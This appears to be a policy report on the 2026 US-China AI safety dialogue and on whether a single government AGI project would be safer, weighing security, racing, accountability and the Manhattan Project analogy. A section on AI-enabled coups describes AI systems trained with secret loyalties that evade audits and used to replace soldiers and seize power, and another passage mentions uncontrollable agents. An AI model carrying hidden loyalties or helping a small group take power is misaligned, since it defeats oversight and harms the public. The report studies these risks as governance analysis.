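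Direct US-China talks on AI safety had stopped until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Officials held the first session in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the two presidents formally established the dialogue in Washington. They agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

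Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, he added that the two countries expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The leading country gives up little by sharing test methods, because a better test for dangerous behaviour doesn't by itself make a rival's model more capable.

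The incident channel could be useful if an AI agent accidentally attacked a hospital or power grid and the victim's government suspected a deliberate attack. To learn of such incidents, both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious ones, Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA. They would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The US Super Intelligence Force is setting up an early-warning system with developers, which could provide some of the US reporting.

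Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both wanted at least some minimum limits. Asked what the minimum was, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026).

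Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA. The Chinese account refers to human control in general and includes no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. By 28 November neither government had explained how the rule would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

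None of this limits how fast either country trains its models. The dialogue could still lower e a little if officials come to expect honest warnings from each other. But the dialogue remains tied to the trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry has said it will handle the follow-up there, and the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027.

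## Would a single government-run project be safer?

A single project would end the race between American developers, which is closer than their race with China. But it might prompt China to move faster, and it would give very few people control of the most capable AI. No country is known to have merged its frontier developers, so supporters and opponents rely mostly on argument and on a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

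American officials have also compared AI development to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

### Who would hold the weights?

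The proposals differ most in who would control the finished model:

| Proposal | Who holds the weights | Who can order their use | What happens to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | A government agency | The president and appointed officials | The state takes them over or hires their researchers |
| Public-private consortium | A joint venture on guarded sites | The government for military uses, the partners for others | They merge their frontier research but may keep selling products |
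| International project | A body owned by several governments | Member governments, by vote | They become its contractors or investors |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the first arrangement, in which the US government directly controls AGI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something closer to the second. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that AI developers and cloud companies will more or less voluntarily form a joint venture with the government by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies would work with the Pentagon as Boeing does, and could develop civilian uses once the immediate danger had passed.

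The research organisation Forethought has worked on the third option in *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty, and has also discussed Intelsat as a model. Intelsat began in 1964 as a satellite network owned by many countries, with votes weighted by investment and the United States as the largest owner. A similar AI project could give allies a share of control without giving each of them a veto.

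Public ownership alone would not create a single project, because companies half-owned by the government could still race each other. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute, which favours free markets, opposes both ideas because officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, goes further than Sanders and wants the government to expropriate the companies.

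### The case for one project

The main benefit of a merged American project would be more time for testing. With no domestic competitor close behind, it could use part of its lead over China, roughly six to eight months in mid-2026, to run tests and still finish first. Aschenbrenner doubts that separate companies could agree to use their lead this way, or that regulators could keep up if AI began to improve itself within months.

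A merged project could also pool compute. At the end of 2025, the five largest American users of compute together had about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. If OpenAI's compute doubled every nine months, it would need about 16 months to reach that total. However, many of those chips serve customers, so the project would gain much less unless it shut down existing products.

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government-run project, because only the government can provide the vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection needed against Chinese spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. No public evidence confirms this, though the 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic make it easier to believe.

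A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. A very large project would need more people and buildings, which give spies more ways in. Government control would not guarantee security either, since Edward Snowden took secrets from the NSA.

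### A dilemma for the project's guards

A national project would show rivals where the most important work was happening. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is bad for the government running the project whether or not rivals can steal from it. If they can, they can keep up with the project, and if they can't, they have a reason to attack it before it finishes.

Their argument starts from a claim that supporters of racing make, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed rival that believes this would expect to lose its ability to deter an attack. It might then risk a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, much as in the sabotage theory known as MAIM. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the project to avoid that risk:

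- Rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, in which case there is little reason to race them.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely for something that uses so many chips and so much electricity.
- Rivals think they can still win, which means the lead is too small to allow a pause.

The argument that countries falling behind in AI might attack is based partly on a war game in which such countries regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players in a game risk nothing, so this is weak evidence about real governments. The argument is also much weaker if AI improves gradually, because rivals could then keep up without attacking.

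Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, also oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI (Nusca, 2025, *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*). Forethought expects China would probably respond to an American merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal weights, and might even blockade Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that a race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war.

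Whether restraint is a realistic alternative depends on trust. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is the better choice when:

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above one in nine, so a state needs only a little confidence in its rival. But the threshold is low because of the invented scores. The paper also imagines a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back, and in that case the United States would go ahead. Restraint therefore depends on inspections that can lower the chance that China builds one, and undeclared chips make such inspections difficult.

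### How a few people could misuse exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. The danger they describe comes from AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It could develop like this:

1. A few officials or project leaders get sole access to such a system. No competitor sells anything similar, so nobody else can match it.
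2. They make the system loyal to themselves. They can do this openly, by having it obey only them, or train in a secret loyalty that tests don't detect.
3. They replace soldiers and officials with copies of the system.
4. They use its skills to gain more power until they can take over, for example by turning military robots against the elected government.

The third step matters most because a coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI that obeys one leader would remove this obstacle.

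Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects ban such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. With a single project, a government could not buy from several independent suppliers, at least domestically. A single project would also make audits harder, since fewer people outside it would have the expertise to find a secret loyalty.

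Aschenbrenner replies that private control is worse. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, while courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained a powerful US military for centuries. He suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. His argument is a good one against leaving such a system to one company, but it is weaker as a case for a single government project, because the restraints he trusts depend partly on people that AI would replace.

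Government control can also mean control by one person. Gibbons notes that the US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, although some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. She sees a similar danger in company heads deciding alone whether to release a powerful model. An AI project run like the US nuclear arsenal would move that decision from the heads of several companies to one politician.

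### How good is the Manhattan Project comparison?

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the modern equivalent at about $100 billion, roughly the yearly investment committed to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Private companies can therefore raise money on that scale for AI, whereas in 1942 only a government would pay for a bomb because nobody else could legally buy one.

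The Manhattan Project is also a poor example of a government acting quickly. Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, but the full effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner himself recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got just $6,000 for his research, and that his colleague Leo Szilard thought official slowness had delayed the work by at least a year.

Secrecy hid the Manhattan Project from Americans better than from the Soviet Union. The project employed more than 120,000 people at its peak, and Vice President Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Soviet spies, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied it. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this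 help, so espionage probably saved it two or three years at most. Other historians often estimate one or two years.

Spying on the bomb project saved the Soviet Union only limited time, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who stole model weights would have much less left to do, since the model is ready to run. If the theft saved China even one year, it would wipe out the American lead. But a stolen model may be out of date within a year, while a bomb design stays useful for decades.

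The Manhattan Project also gives reason to doubt that a project with a lead would slow down. By late 1944, American investigators had found that Germany, the rival they feared, was far from building a bomb. The project continued, but the United States was also still fighting Japan. Forethought expects similar pressure in AI, because politicians who justify a project by the need to beat China would struggle to explain a pause.

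Britain joined the American atomic bomb project under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner offers as a model for an AI coalition. The British team included good scientists, but also Fuchs, who was a spy. In 1946 Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation, and Britain had to build its own bomb. A country that joins an American AI project without keeping a copy of the weights could lose access in the same way.

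The clearest flaw in the nuclear comparison is that frontier AI is already a commercial product. Companies and ministries rely on it, and taking the best models off the market would hurt them immediately. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral calls the comparison counter-productive and recommends learning from the Human Genome Project instead. That project shows that governments can organise large-scale research for public benefit, but it made its data public, and doing the same with a model that could help attackers would be dangerous.

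### The options compared

The table also includes the present arrangement, in which several companies operate under some regulation. Each entry is marked E if it rests mainly on evidence and A if it rests mainly on argument.

| Option | Security | Racing | Accountability | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | Outsiders reached internal systems at two leading developers in 2026 (E) | Leads over domestic rivals are short (E) | Companies can challenge the government in court (E) | Already exists (E) |
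| National project | Better protection, but more determined attackers (A) | No domestic race, but China may speed up (A) | Few independent experts or suppliers (A) | Current law provides no general power to seize AI companies (E) |
| Consortium | Similar, with more organisations to protect (A) | Similar, unless the partners keep competing (A) | Partners might refuse some orders (A) | No merger by May 2026 (E) |
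| International project | More countries to protect against spies (A) | Could end the race with China only if China joins or agrees to limits (A) | Members can restrain one another (A) | Worked for satellites, which is weak evidence for AI (E) |

The date in the consortium row comes from *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), which also found that Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner expected. His deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed, so the prediction could still come true.

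Forethought thinks centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but calls this very uncertain. It thinks the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. For instance, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, and let competing companies adapt and sell the models. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Either design would keep some competition, but a government could later end that competition.

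The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants to slow AI development without centralising it. Its July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, make laboratories more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This would avoid giving one group sole access to superintelligence, but many competitors would have to accept the same delay.
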